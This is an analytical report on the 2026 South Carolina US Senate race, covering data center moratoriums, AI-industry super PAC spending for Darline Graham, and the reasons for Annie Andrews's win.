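In *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail*, O'Toole (2026) counted 13 counties that had enacted their own data center moratoriums since January, six of them in September, and at least two more that were considering one. South Carolina has 46 counties, so more than a quarter had stopped approving new projects before the Senate election.

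Some Republicans wanted to go further. In May Nancy Mace, who had beaten Andrews in the 2022 House race and was now running for governor, called for a one-year statewide halt. "South Carolina is not Big Tech's personal power grid," she said in her office's *Rep. Nancy Mace Calls For One-Year Moratorium On New Data Centers* (2026). Andrews's idea was therefore less unusual in South Carolina than the party labels suggest, though she wanted a two-year halt.

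| Proposal or measure | Area | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.5286, state bill | South Carolina | Until January 1, 2028 | February 2026 |
| Nancy Mace's proposal | South Carolina | One year | May 2026 |
| York County | One county | Nine months | June 2026 |
| Spartanburg County | One county | One year | First vote by July 2026 |
| Clarendon County | One county | Six months | By early October 2026 |
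| Annie Andrews's proposal | Not specified | Two years | 2026 campaign |

Spartanburg County's moratorium covers only future development, so it doesn't stop the $2.8 billion project that prompted much of the anger. In York County, people immediately asked what would happen to projects already under construction, the subject of WSOC-TV's *How a nine-month data center moratorium in SC impacts projects under construction* (2026). Environmental advocates welcomed Clarendon County's pause but wanted the county to close a loophole in it, according to The Sumter Item's *State advocates welcome new data center moratorium in Clarendon* (2026). Andrews's halt would have faced the same problem, because exempting work under way would have done nothing for many of the people who were most upset, and stopping it would probably have led companies that had already spent large sums to sue.

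### What a two-year halt would cost and buy

If South Carolina alone halted data centers, it would mainly lose investment. Andrade (2026), in *Data centers can bring opportunities and revenue to South Carolina*, points to the billions that companies have put into data centers there, including Google's, in Berkeley County since 2007. Andrade runs a group that promotes the Charleston tech industry, but the basic point is sound. Developers who can't build in South Carolina can go to Georgia, and some won't come back two years later.

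Such a halt would hardly affect the country's computing capacity, which weakens the argument about China. According to WRHI, the United States has more than 4,000 data centers, and less than 1 percent of them are in South Carolina. The state's share of the largest planned centers could be higher, but developers could still build most of those in other states.

Under a national moratorium, developers couldn't build in another state instead, and two years is a long time in AI. Existing data centers would keep running, and those under construction might still open, so the shortage would grow gradually as demand rose. But American companies would eventually have less computing power than they had planned for, while China kept building. Graham's warning is therefore a strong argument against a national moratorium but a weak one against a state moratorium, and it is unclear from Andrews's wording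 which she was proposing.

The case for a statewide halt rests on bargaining power and time. If a county asks for too much, a developer with several possible sites can threaten to take the project to another county. That threat disappears if no county in the state can approve a data center for two years. The county moratoriums don't remove it, because developers can still turn to the 33 counties without one.

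But the threat returns when the halt ends, unless the state has adopted common rules by then. Two years would give the legislature two annual sessions to write them, whereas S.867 had only 15 weeks between its introduction and the scheduled end of the session. Households would get lasting protection if lawmakers used the time to require long-term contracts and financial guarantees. Otherwise, the state would have delayed the same dispute and lost some investment.

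A fixed end date makes the second outcome more likely, since opponents of regulation can wait for the moratorium to expire. A Minnesota bill described by S&P Global avoids this by halting local permits until the state's utility regulators have reported on energy use, water use and other effects. The best argument against a moratorium is that lawmakers could pass the same protections without stopping construction, but the best argument for one is that South Carolina's legislature had just failed to pass them.

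### Local control and the China argument

Graham's two main claims are that the United States needs data centers to stay ahead of China and that counties should be free to refuse them. These claims are in tension because, if counties can refuse, the country gets only as many data centers as local officials will accept, and by Graham's first claim, each refusal harms national security.

The claims are compatible as long as enough places approve data centers. The United States has thousands of counties, many of them short of tax revenue, and a company needs only a few good sites. On this view, Graham objected to a government halting construction everywhere, but not to a county rejecting a particular project.

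But this position was becoming harder to hold. About 6 in 10 Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, wanted to limit the number of new data centers, according to the poll the Associated Press cited in September. A county moratorium is also an act of local control, and her own state had 13 of them, so she could not consistently oppose moratoriums and support local control unless she meant only state and national moratoriums.

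New York's governor imposed a statewide moratorium on data centers, while Maine's vetoed one. Some states have put construction ahead of local control. *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, in The Regulatory Review, describes how they make towns process permits faster and limit the grounds on which towns can refuse them. Graham does not appear to have said whether she would do the same if too many counties refused data centers.

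Andrews's two-year halt had a similar problem. It would have blocked data centers even in communities that approved them. In Colleton County, where residents disagree about the Green Pond project, the halt would have blocked it during that time whatever they decided.

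## What American Mission and Building the Future spent for Graham

Leading the Future's network spent more to support Darline Graham than any other candidate in 2026. By early December, Citation Needed had listed $5.2 million in spending on Graham, split almost evenly between American Mission and Building the Future. That was more than a quarter of everything the network spent on Republicans. The Republican with the next-highest total was Julia Letlow, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, at $1.2 million. Across both parties, the network spent more only on Alex Bores, whom it spent $8.2 million to defeat.

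### American Mission's spending

American Mission first spent money on the seat while Lindsey Graham held it. On June 1, eight days before the Republican primary, it spent $374,286 on ads and text messages supporting him, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*. AI super PACs usually made safe choices like this one.

American Mission apparently stayed out of the special primary on August 11. The tracker assigns all of its spending for Darline Graham to the August 25 runoff and the general election, so its first ads for her can't have run before she finished first in that primary. By then she had said in a debate that she supported data centers. American Mission may have been rewarding a friendly candidate, or it may have waited for a leader to emerge, as it did with Tom Sell in Texas.

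Citation Needed reported that American Mission had spent $1,194,965 on Graham by early October. American Mission's final total was about $2.7 million (the $5.2 million minus Building the Future's share), so it spent more than half of its money in the last month of the campaign.

| Date in 2026 | Super PAC | Supported | Amount | Election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | American Mission | Lindsey Graham | $374,286 | June primary |
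| After August 11, to early October | American Mission | Darline Graham | $1,194,965 | Runoff and general |
| Early October to November 3 | American Mission | Darline Graham | About $1.5 million | General |
| From October 17 | Building the Future | Darline Graham | $2.51 million | General |

Another version of the tracker's South Carolina page gives $2,291,378 for Darline Graham, but in that figure Citation Needed combines spending by American Mission and Fellowship PAC, a cryptocurrency group. Crypto groups had also spent $550,000 on Lindsey Graham. Because the tracker covers both industries, using its combined totals would overstate the AI money.

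On FEC forms, committees describe the purpose of each expense in a few words, such as "media production". The forms don't include the ads, so the filings can show how American Mission reached South Carolina voters but not what it told them about Graham.

### How Building the Future arose

By late summer some Republicans saw data centers as a danger to their candidates. In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, wrote a memo about the "toxic" data center industry. The committee's chairman was Tim Scott, Graham's fellow senator from South Carolina.

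The industry responded by spending more. Curi (2026) wrote on August 31, in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, that the backlash was becoming a defining issue of the midterms and that supporters were "punching back". According to Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, said it had $50 million for campaigns supporting data centers, starting in three battleground states.

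The $50 million is the group's own figure. The $5.2 million for Graham covers only independent expenditures, so it would leave out any issue ads that Build American AI ran in South Carolina.

Building the Future, the network's committee for candidates who favor data centers, followed late in the campaign. American Mission could have paid for the same ads, so the new committee wasn't needed to help Graham. But a separate name may have helped show politicians that supporting the industry brought money, just after a party committee had told them the industry was toxic. The new committee could also have supported Democrats, which American Mission does not.

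In practice, Building the Future supported only one candidate. Transformer lists $2.51 million in independent expenditures by the group as of December 1, all of it for Graham. The group initially reserved $1.5 million of advertising, and its ads began on October 17, so it added about $1 million in the last two and a half weeks of the campaign.

The ads praised Graham's work for blind residents and did not mention data centers, which she supported and thought the country needed. This was a sensible way to help her, because her years at the Commission for the Blind were her best answer to doubts about her experience. But it was an odd choice for a committee whose stated purpose was data centers. American Mission's ads in the Texas primaries had also mostly avoided AI.

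### Why the totals differ

The $4.8 million figure comes from Stan's article of November 5, two days after the election. The tracker's $5.2 million figure is from a month later. Allowing for rounding, the gap is between $300,000 and $500,000.

Late reporting could explain it. In the final weeks, committees had to report spending within 24 hours, so the last reports should have reached the FEC by about November 4. But according to a notice on the tracker, recent expenditures may not appear right away, and an article published on November 5 could easily have relied on a count from before the election.

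Adding the $374,286 for Lindsey Graham to the $4.8 million gives $5.17 million, which could also explain the $5.2 million figure. But the tracker would have to have combined the brother's and sister's totals on its network page, which lists the $5.2 million under Darline's name, even though its South Carolina page lists the two separately.

It's also possible that the $4.8 million covers only the general election, as the phrase "general election bet" implies, in which case American Mission spent roughly $400,000 on the runoff. That is plausible because some of the $1,194,965 it had spent by early October went to the runoff, but Stan's article doesn't separate spending on the two elections.

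Late reporting is the most likely explanation, because such totals normally grow as filings come in and it doesn't assume the tracker made a mistake. The totals alone can't rule out the other two explanations. In any case, $5.2 million is the better figure for what the two groups spent on Darline Graham over the whole campaign.

### How much went to the general election

All of Building the Future's money went to the general election, since its ads started almost eight weeks after the runoff. So did whatever American Mission spent after early October. It is unclear how American Mission split the other $1,194,965 between the runoff and the general election. The two groups' general election total could be anywhere from about $4 million, if all of that money went to the runoff, to close to $5.2 million, if very little did.

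At least three-quarters of the money was for November, so calling it a general election bet is mostly right. Stan cites a WIRED report that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Graham's share of that would be roughly 40 to 50 percent. By comparison, American Mission spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, another Republican it backed in November.

### Who paid for Building the Future's ads

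South Carolinians who saw the ads could not look up the donors before they voted. Building the Future had reported no receipts through September 30. The last regular report before the election covered the period up to October 14, and the ads began three days later. A committee that received its money after October 14 did not have to name the source until the post-election report, due on December 3.

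In early December both trackers still showed no money raised by Building the Future. Citation Needed's zero may only reflect how it counts. It lists $250,000 raised for American Mission, which had received $20 million from Leading the Future by midyear, so its "raised" figure evidently excludes transfers within the network. If Leading the Future also funded Building the Future, Citation Needed would show zero for it even with complete filings.

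Leading the Future is the most likely source of the money. The same people run both committees, Leading the Future had enough cash, and Citation Needed says the whole network draws on the same core backers. If so, the money for the ads came mostly from Leading the Future's four main donors. But a committee devoted to data centers could also attract new donors, such as developers or utilities, and only an itemized report of its receipts would rule that out.

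### The complaint about American Mission's vendor

The recipients of American Mission's money are also hard to identify. On May 5, before the group had spent anything on either Graham, Campaign Legal Center accused it and Think Big of hiding whom they pay. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that the complaint involved more than $10 million.

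American Mission had sent about 94 percent of its $4.4 million in spending, including all of its independent expenditures, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026). Think Big had sent nearly 97 percent of its money to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. Both are Delaware companies formed on October 30, 2025, with addresses at mail centers in Nevada and no websites. Summit Ridge's only other known client was a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funded.

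American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital ads, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. Campaign Legal Center argues that a new company with almost no clients is unlikely to do all of this itself. It thinks both companies pass the money on to the firms that do the work, whose names are not made public.

Federal law requires a committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but it doesn't have to name the subcontractors of a genuine vendor. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC drew this distinction by considering whether the vendor was separate from the committee, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. In a later case, the FEC concluded that Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign should have named an Iowa state senator it paid through one of its consultants,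 because he did no work for the consultant.

The evidence against Summit Ridge is strong but circumstantial. The complaint doesn't identify the company's owners, its staff or any firm that it paid. FEC commissioners have also disagreed about when a committee must name its vendor's subcontractors. In 2022 three of them voted to dismiss a similar complaint about a Trump committee, partly because they thought the committee had to do so only if the vendor was a mere conduit. Campaign Legal Center disagrees with that reading, but under it the center would probably have to show that Summit Ridge did no real work of its own, which is difficult without an investigation.

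American Mission kept using Summit Ridge. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on July 25, shows $56,452 going to the company for text messages and media production supporting Harriet Hageman in Wyoming. The runoff campaign began less than three weeks later, so Summit Ridge was probably the vendor for the Graham ads as well.

The names of the firms behind the ads matter because shared vendors can be evidence of illegal coordination. Darline Graham's campaign had taken over her brother's experienced staff, and without those names voters could not check whether any of the firms that made American Mission's ads also worked for her. There is no evidence that any did. In the Hageman filing, American Mission's treasurer certified under penalty of perjury that the group had not coordinated the spending with a candidate.

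### What the candidates raised

By October 14, Graham's campaign had raised $1,917,646 and spent $1,283,216, according to the FEC's *Graham, Darline*. Individuals had given $724,282 of the money raised, political committees $499,500, and other authorized committees $672,864. The authorized committees were probably joint fundraising accounts, given the $2,000 limit on transfers from her brother's campaign.

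His leftover money could also help her. His campaign sent $500,000 to the National Republican Senatorial Committee, and News From The States reported that she had access to it.

The two AI super PACs spent $4.8 million, 2.5 times everything Graham's campaign had raised. The later figure of $5.2 million was about 2.7 times the campaign's total. Their spending was also about seven times what individual donors had given her. Citation Needed counted only $34,116 in direct gifts from the tech industry, which came from Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft, Palantir and one other company, or from their executives.

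Andrews had raised $24.2 million by the same date, more than 12 times as much as Graham. Legis1 (2026) put Andrews's total at about $10.8 million in late August, so her fundraising sped up sharply as the general election approached. Even with all of the AI money in her own account, Graham would have had about $7.1 million, less than a third of what Andrews raised.

The difference in airtime was probably even larger. In the 60 days before a general election, television stations must charge candidates their lowest rate for a given kind of spot, but they can charge super PACs whatever they will pay. Andrews could therefore buy more advertising per dollar than American Mission. However, she had been running since May 2025 and had already spent part of her money.

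### Other outside groups

In the runoff, AI industry money was a minor part of the help Graham received. The biggest spender was Security Is Strength, a super PAC allied with her. Security Is Strength PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed three days before the runoff, shows a running total of $2,636,875 for the runoff alone. FITSNews described pro-Graham groups' ads against Ralph Norman as a "blitzkrieg of negative campaigning". In the first round, Security Is Strength had attacked Russell Fry in an ad with AI-generated content, according to AdImpact, which tracks political advertising.

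MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, added $827,711 for text messages and phone calls on August 24, the day before the vote. This was its largest independent expenditure so far that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump super PAC pours $828,000 into South Carolina to boost Graham Nordone* (2026). The sum was still small for a group that held more than $400 million, according to KLKN-TV's *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham on final day*.

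Norman had less help. Groups aligned with Nikki Haley, whom he had supported for president, spent more than $700,000 to support him. Michigan Public's *South Carolina U.S. senate runoff election will test Trump's endorsement* (2026) called Haley the biggest outside player on his side. Norman also put $400,000 of his own money into his campaign.

| Source of outside money | Helped | Amount | Election |
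|---|---|---|---|
| Security Is Strength | Graham | $2,636,875 by August 22 | Runoff |
| MAGA Inc. | Graham | $827,711 on August 24 | Runoff |
| Haley-aligned groups | Norman | More than $700,000 | Runoff |
| American Mission | Graham | About $2.7 million | Runoff and general |
| Building the Future | Graham | $2.51 million | General |
| Republican super PAC | Graham | $5 million, reported October 6 | General |

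American Mission's $1,194,965 includes general election spending. Even if all of it had gone to the runoff, it would have been only about a quarter of what American Mission, Security Is Strength and MAGA Inc. together spent on that vote, so the group's actual share was smaller. AI money could still have mattered in a runoff that Graham won by less than five points, but so could the larger sums from the other two groups.

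The AI groups' share was much larger in the general election, but they were not the only spenders. On October 6, CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate* reported, citing unnamed sources, that a Republican super PAC was putting $5 million into the race. That was about as much as the two AI super PACs spent on Graham in total.

Other groups had been spending since early September, and by mid-October they had put about $6.6 million into helping Graham. That count comes from the Post and Courier, a Charleston newspaper, as reported in *Darline Graham Gets $6.6 MILLION From Outside Groups in Campaign Bailout* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to Republicans. About $4.5 million went to attacks on Andrews and $2.1 million to ads promoting Graham. Most of the total came from Security Is Strength. The newspaper also found that Graham's side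 had outspent Andrews by roughly $3 million over those weeks.

Andrews's huge fundraising lead therefore overstates her advantage in the fall, when outside groups spending for Graham made up much of her campaign's shortfall. Adding these figures together wouldn't give the groups' exact total, because the newspaper's count may include American Mission's early ads and part of the $5 million from the Republican super PAC, and it ends before Building the Future's ads had run for long.

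Unlike Graham's other allies, American Mission and Building the Future reported no spending against Andrews and spent only on promoting Graham. Their network spent $8.2 million against Democrats in 2026, all of it to defeat Bores.

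## Whether the industry's support became a campaign issue

Data centers were an issue in South Carolina before the AI super PACs spent anything on the Senate race. The super PACs' spending became an issue later, though a smaller one, mainly because Annie Andrews and her allies said it was why Graham supported data centers.

Graham's own words could have hurt her if voters objected to data centers, even without any outside spending on her behalf. If voters objected to the money, the super PACs supporting her may have hurt her campaign.

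### Data centers before the AI money

On May 18, Nancy Mace called for a one-year halt and accused companies of driving up energy demand and leaving families and small businesses to "pick up the tab", according to her office. American Mission first spent money on the Senate seat two weeks later, in support of Lindsey Graham. Russell Fry attacked Darline Graham over data centers on August 4, before American Mission had spent anything on her.

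The subject also came up in the governor's race. In early October, Republican Alan Wilson and Democrat Jermaine Johnson discussed data centers in what was probably their only debate (Garcia, 2026, *What SC's GOP and Dem gov candidates said about data centers, taxes*).

Democrats elsewhere were making the same attacks. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large tech companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran ads about "tech accountability" between July and the end of October (*The AI Election*, 2026). The ads came from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. For 2020 to 2024, the group had found only two ads from Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech.

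The group's search terms included "surveillance" and "online safety" as well as "data center", so not all of the ads were about data centers. A race also counted if it had only one ad. But campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it, so many of them must have thought this one worked. Andrews would probably have attacked Graham over data centers even if the AI industry had stayed out of the race.

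Dan Cassino, a political scientist at Fairleigh Dickinson University, told Roll Call that voters blamed data centers for their higher electricity bills, which made the centers part of the debate over the cost of living. He thought sitting members of Congress might find the issue easier than candidates from state and local government. In Ohio, for example, Sherrod Brown could attack Senator Jon Husted over tax breaks that the state gave tech companies while Husted was lieutenant governor.

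Graham had no such record, so her opponents had to rely mostly on what she had said about data centers and who was spending money to elect her.

### The August question about $500,000

On August 19, six days before the runoff, a voter asked Graham why she "took that money", meaning $500,000 from a political action committee. Early voting began that day, according to *Darline Graham and Ralph Norman exchange jabs, make cases to voters* (Garcia, 2026). Raw Story's *Darline Graham fumbles again over $500K donation from politically toxic group* (2026) described the committee as aligned with AI data centers but did not name it.

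The group was probably American Mission, the only AI super PAC known to have supported her by early October. The sum is far above the limit for an ordinary PAC donation but well within what American Mission had spent on her by then. If it was American Mission, at least $500,000 of the group's money went to the runoff, and the two AI super PACs spent no more than about $4.7 million on the general election.

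Instead of answering his question, Graham first said that data centers should be accountable to "local control" and asked the man whether he wanted China to take the lead in AI. When he pressed her about the money, she asked whether he knew how PAC contributions worked. He said he did, and she told him she had "no control over the PAC money coming in or how it is spent". When he persisted, she moved on to someone else. C-SPAN posted the exchange online.

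Graham was right that, legally, a candidate can't refuse a super PAC's ads. Raw Story wrote that her campaign could have refused the donation, which would be true of a contribution to the campaign itself. Graham could still have said whether she wanted the help, or asked the group to stop.

Graham gave Fox Carolina News a clearer answer around the same time, when a reporter asked about all the super PACs supporting her. She repeated her point about control, then said, "I'm appreciative of all support," according to E&E News' *Norman looks to flip the script against solar donors*.

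Raw Story said the exchange with the voter gave Ralph Norman more to attack Graham with, but there is no sign that he used it. He attacked her over solar donors instead, after she criticized him at the August 18 debate for his work against green energy tax credits. The conservative radio host John Fredericks joined in with a video claiming that "dark money" and Democrats' money led to Graham.

In a Republican runoff, accusing an opponent of ties to green energy was probably more useful than accusing them of ties to AI, an industry Trump supported. AI money was a more natural subject for a Democrat to raise.

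### "Data Center Darline"

Andrews's campaign was calling Graham "Data Center Darline" by September 28, when it last updated its attack site of the same name. The nickname may be older, but this is its earliest known dated use. The site links to a television report from September 18, so the campaign probably finished the site within the next ten days.

The site opens with Graham's statements in favor of data centers. Further down, the Annie Andrews campaign wrote that a "pro-AI super PAC" had spent more than $1.1 million to "install their puppet". It named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the people behind the money. The campaign identified the donors correctly, although their money had first passed through Leading the Future.

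The site's text doesn't name American Mission, but the amount fits that group's spending. The site links to the FEC's list of one committee's spending on Graham, so anyone who followed the link could have identified the group. The campaign could hardly have mentioned Building the Future, because that group's ads began almost three weeks later.

The campaign also suggested that the money explained Graham's views. After describing her support for tax breaks, it asked "Wonder why?" and told readers to follow the money. But Graham said on August 3 that she was for data centers, and American Mission did not start spending on her until after the August 11 primary.

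Darline Graham probably already agreed with Trump's policy of promoting AI, and the industry probably picked a candidate who shared its view. It's possible but less likely that she hoped for the industry's help, because American Mission had supported her brother in June and she had kept his experienced staff.

Andrews had criticized Lindsey Graham in 2025 for his ties to Elon Musk, and the attack let her make a similar case against his sister. Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that Andrews often repeated the nickname on the campaign trail. Rouhandeh adds that the nickname might not have been so bad two years earlier, because data centers were seen as promising economic development.

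In a statement for the same article, published on October 30, Andrews said voters wanted a senator who would "stand up to data centers and special interests", but she did not say which special interests she meant. She also mentioned lower costs, ending the war and fixing health care. Graham's team did not respond to Rouhandeh's request for comment.

### An ad about who was paying

By late October, Government That Works PAC, an outside group supporting Democratic Senate candidates, had made an ad about the money behind Graham's campaign. It showed portraits of former South Carolina leaders while a narrator asked whether Graham was ready to join them. The narrator said Washington insiders had handpicked her and that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". The ad ended with the nickname "Data Center Darline" and a warning that she would put the data centers'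 needs first.

The AI super PACs gave nothing to Graham's campaign, so the ad was wrong about how they supported Graham. But "bankrolling" fairly described how much they spent.

The ad also made the donors' motives less clear. Their main goal was federal preemption, which few voters had heard of, while many had opinions about data centers. The simpler accusation about data centers was easier to defend because Building the Future's stated purpose was to help candidates who favored them.

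Rouhandeh called Government That Works a "dark money" group, meaning one that does not reveal its donors. Its ad therefore informed voters about Graham's backers without identifying the donors who paid for it.

The wording was similar to ads in other states. In Texas, Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico said in an ad quoted by Roll Call that "the data centers bankrolled Paxton", his Republican opponent. A North Carolina ad attacked Republican House candidate Laurie Buckhout over an AI super PAC's support for her, according to Tech Oversight. Democrats had found they could attack Republicans over industry money in many places, and the large sums spent on Graham gave them an unusually good example.

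### The October 11 debate

Andrews and Graham met on October 11 for what was probably their only debate, three months after Lindsey Graham's death. Everyone on the stage was a woman, a first for a US Senate seat in South Carolina. *Social Security, data centers and healthcare* (News From The States, 2026) put data centers in its headline alongside two familiar political issues.

That is good evidence that data centers had become a major topic by then. The headline doesn't mention donors or super PACs, which suggests the money got less attention, though there may still have been an exchange about it. Building the Future could not have been a target because it had not yet run an ad.

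### Disagreement among voters

Reporters interviewed two Republican voters who disagreed about data centers, one of them a party volunteer in Spartanburg County, the site of the $2.8 billion project. The interviews show disagreement within the party, but not how many Republicans held each view or whether the issue changed anyone's vote.

The day after the election, WSOC-TV reported that the candidates had disagreed about data centers and that their positions had "hit close to home" for some voters. The station is based in Charlotte, just across the state line from York County, where residents had complained about the QTS development and had more reason than most South Carolinians to care about the subject.

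### How visible the backing was

Building the Future's ads didn't mention data centers, so someone who saw only those ads would have had little reason to connect Graham with the AI industry. Federal rules require a super PAC to put its name on its ads, but neither "American Mission" nor "Building the Future" sounds like an AI group.

National outlets did not report on Building the Future until October 26, nine days after its ads began and eight days before the election. Some people had already voted by then, because South Carolina opens early voting about two weeks before a general election.

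Earlier national coverage of outside money in the race had focused on a Republican super PAC. On October 6, CBS News reported on the group's $5 million effort as Trump stepped up his attacks on Andrews. Even coverage of AI money could give the impression that the industry had largely withdrawn. On October 29, Sledge reported that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

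Rouhandeh's article the next day, four days before the election, did focus on Graham. It reported that she had "received" $4.5 million from pro-AI groups, more than three times as much as any other candidate. The word "received" repeats the mistake in the outside ad, but the article made clear that the industry was spending more to help her than to help any other candidate.

Andrews's side had been linking Graham to the AI industry for at least a month by then, and Andrews had far more money than Graham to spread the message. Voters who knew about the industry's support had therefore probably heard about it from Graham's opponents, who presented it as a reason to vote against her. How many voters heard is unclear, because traffic to the attack site and the budget for the Government That Works ad are not public.

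## The result and what explains it

Annie Andrews won the November 3 election with 1,044,001 votes, or 51.14 percent. Darline Graham received 952,191, or 46.64 percent, 91,810 fewer than Andrews. Minor-party candidates and write-ins together received about 45,000 votes, so Graham would have lost even if she had won all of those votes.

According to Hunter (2026), in *Annie Andrews pulls off stunning Senate upset in South Carolina*, Andrews was the first Democrat to win a Senate race in the state since 1998. She was also the first woman the state's voters elected to the Senate, since Graham had been appointed, and the first Democrat to win any statewide office since 2006. She carried 25 of the 46 counties, including the largest, Greenville, which she won by 4,844 votes. Graham's biggest lead was in Horry County, where she had also led by a wide margin in the runoff.

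Some South Carolina Republicans did not think the bad national climate fully explained the result and looked for strategic errors, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *South Carolina Republicans Fracture Over Stunning Upset* (2026).

### Polls and forecasts

Most polls showed a close race with Graham slightly ahead. Five polling averages from the last two days ranged from Andrews ahead by 0.1 points to Graham ahead by 2.6, so they missed the final margin by 4.4 to 7.1 points. Of 13 forecasters and news outlets that rated the race, ten gave Graham a slight edge and three called it a toss-up. Even a close race was a surprise, and the headline of ABC News' *South Carolina Senate race gets unexpectedly close* (2026) linked it to Graham's stumbles.

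The polls made a similar mistake in the governor's race. The last three had the Republican, Alan Wilson, ahead by 7 to 15 points, and he won by 4.5. This makes it more likely that pollsters underestimated how many Democrats would vote than that they misjudged only Graham. Democratic turnout was very high, and Black turnout was close to that of a presidential election.

Andrews's campaign said afterward that its own October polls had consistently shown her ahead, and that it kept them private to avoid drawing more attention to the race from national Republicans. One late public poll, by the Democratic firm Patinkin Research Strategies, came close to the result. It surveyed 500 voters between October 27 and 29 and had Andrews ahead 48 to 43 (*South Carolina Statewide Topline Report*, 2026).

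### The other races on the same ballot

Republicans won the other statewide offices, including the three in the table below. Graham received 256 fewer votes than Jason Belton, the Democrat who lost the race for secretary of state by six points.

| Office | Republican | Democrat | Republican margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of state | Mark Hammond, 52.97% | Jason Belton, 46.98% | +6.0 points |
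| Attorney general | David Stumbo, 52.30% | Richard Hricik, 47.64% | +4.7 points |
| Governor | Alan Wilson, 51.58% | Jermaine Johnson, 47.13% | +4.5 points |
| US Senate | Darline Graham, 46.64% | Annie Andrews, 51.14% | −4.5 points |

In the final count, Graham's margin was 9 points worse than Wilson's. On election night, *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night* (Gioino, 2026) put the gap at about 10 points.

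This comparison is useful because nearly the same people voted in both races. High Democratic turnout, the economy and Trump's unpopularity hurt Wilson as well as Graham, so they can't easily explain why Wilson won and Graham lost. Something particular to the Senate race must account for most of the 9 points.

The difference between federal and state offices probably explains only part of the gap between Graham's result and Wilson's. Anger at Trump might have hurt Graham more than Wilson because senators, unlike governors, vote on the president's agenda. But House members vote on it too, and Andrews ran ahead of all seven Democrats running for the House in South Carolina. Three of the congressional districts she carried elected Republicans to the House.

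The vote totals also suggest roughly how many people split their tickets. Graham received 99,143 fewer votes than Wilson, so at least that many of his voters did not vote for her. Andrews received 83,467 more than Johnson. Graham would have won if about 46,000 of Andrews's voters, or one in 44, had chosen her instead.

In York County, voters chose both Wilson and Andrews. WSOC TV's *Split-ticket voting emerges as key factor in South Carolina’s historic Senate race* (2026) quotes one man who voted for both and had never before backed a Democrat in a statewide race. He called it "a difficult decision" and gave Graham's candidacy as the main reason.

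His reason may have been common, but we can't confirm that from the totals. Graham's inexperience, Andrews's appeal, Trump's role, the money and the argument over data centers were all specific to the Senate race, and any one of them, or several together, could have produced such a gap.

### The national swing to Democrats

Trump won South Carolina by 17.9 points in 2024, and Lindsey Graham won by 10.3 in 2020 (Silverman and Frank, 2026, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*). Governor Henry McMaster won by about 17.5 points in 2022. Wilson's 4.5-point win was therefore a bad result for a Republican.

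Democrats did unusually well across the South. *The anatomy of three shocking results in the South* (Garcia, 2026) notes that Scott Colom beat a Republican senator in Mississippi, and that Democrats nearly won a Senate seat in Louisiana and came within four points in the race for governor of Alabama. Democrats gained a Senate seat in eight states that Trump carried in 2024, including South Carolina.

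The governor's race gives a rough measure of how much this mattered. The Republican margin there fell by 13 points between 2022 and 2026, and Graham did another 9 points worse than Wilson. If the two effects add up, a Republican who matched Wilson would have kept the seat by about 4.5 points, and a candidate with Graham's 9-point disadvantage would have won by about 8.5 in a year like 2022.

So Graham probably would have won if she had faced only one of the two problems. Their relative size depends on the starting point, though. Compared with Lindsey Graham's result in 2020, the general decline was only about 6 points, less than the 9 points particular to this race.

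In CNN's exit poll, 52 percent of people who voted for the Senate in 2026 said they had supported Trump in 2024 and 43 percent said they had supported Kamala Harris, a 9-point gap in a state he carried by 18. Some people misremember or misreport their past votes, but the figures fit the reports of high Democratic turnout. The poll also found that 10 percent of Trump's voters chose Andrews, while only 1 percent of Harris's voters chose Graham.

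Turnout alone would not have been enough for Andrews, because Trump's voters still outnumbered Harris's. She also needed Republicans and independents. She won 11 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents.

### Graham's inexperience and Trump's support

The best evidence of Graham's own weakness is a New York Times/Siena poll from the second half of October, in which 51 percent of voters said she lacked the right experience to be an effective senator and 54 percent said Andrews had it. Graham had given doubters an easy example in August when she said national security was not her "thing."

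Andrews had never held public office, while Graham had run a state agency and been a senator for three months. Voters who answered the question were therefore probably judging how capable each candidate seemed rather than comparing their experience.

Many of the 51 percent were Democrats, who might have said the same about any Republican. Republicans' answers are more informative, and 18 percent of Republicans doubted Graham's experience. If the exit poll is right that 11 percent of Republicans voted for Andrews, many of those doubters must have voted for Graham anyway. The doubts were still common enough that they could have caused her defeat.

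The Patinkin poll also found that 58 percent of voters viewed Graham unfavorably and 34 percent favorably, worse than Trump's 52 to 46. Andrews's ratings were 42 percent unfavorable and 49 percent favorable. Forty-eight percent said that Graham being Lindsey Graham's sister made them think the state needed a new voice, while 20 percent said it made them think she would be the conservative senator the state needed.

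Trump had done more than anyone else to make Graham the nominee, and he held three rallies for her. In the Patinkin poll, 45 percent said his support made them more likely to vote for Andrews and 37 percent said it made them more likely to vote for Graham. But the question had no option for people unaffected by his support. Committed supporters of either candidate had to pick an answer, so the results mostly reflect existing preferences.

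Wilson's win also complicates the case against Trump's endorsement, because Trump had endorsed both Wilson and his opponent in the Republican runoff for governor. But Wilson had been attorney general since 2011, so voters could judge him on his own record. Graham had less of a separate reputation to protect her.

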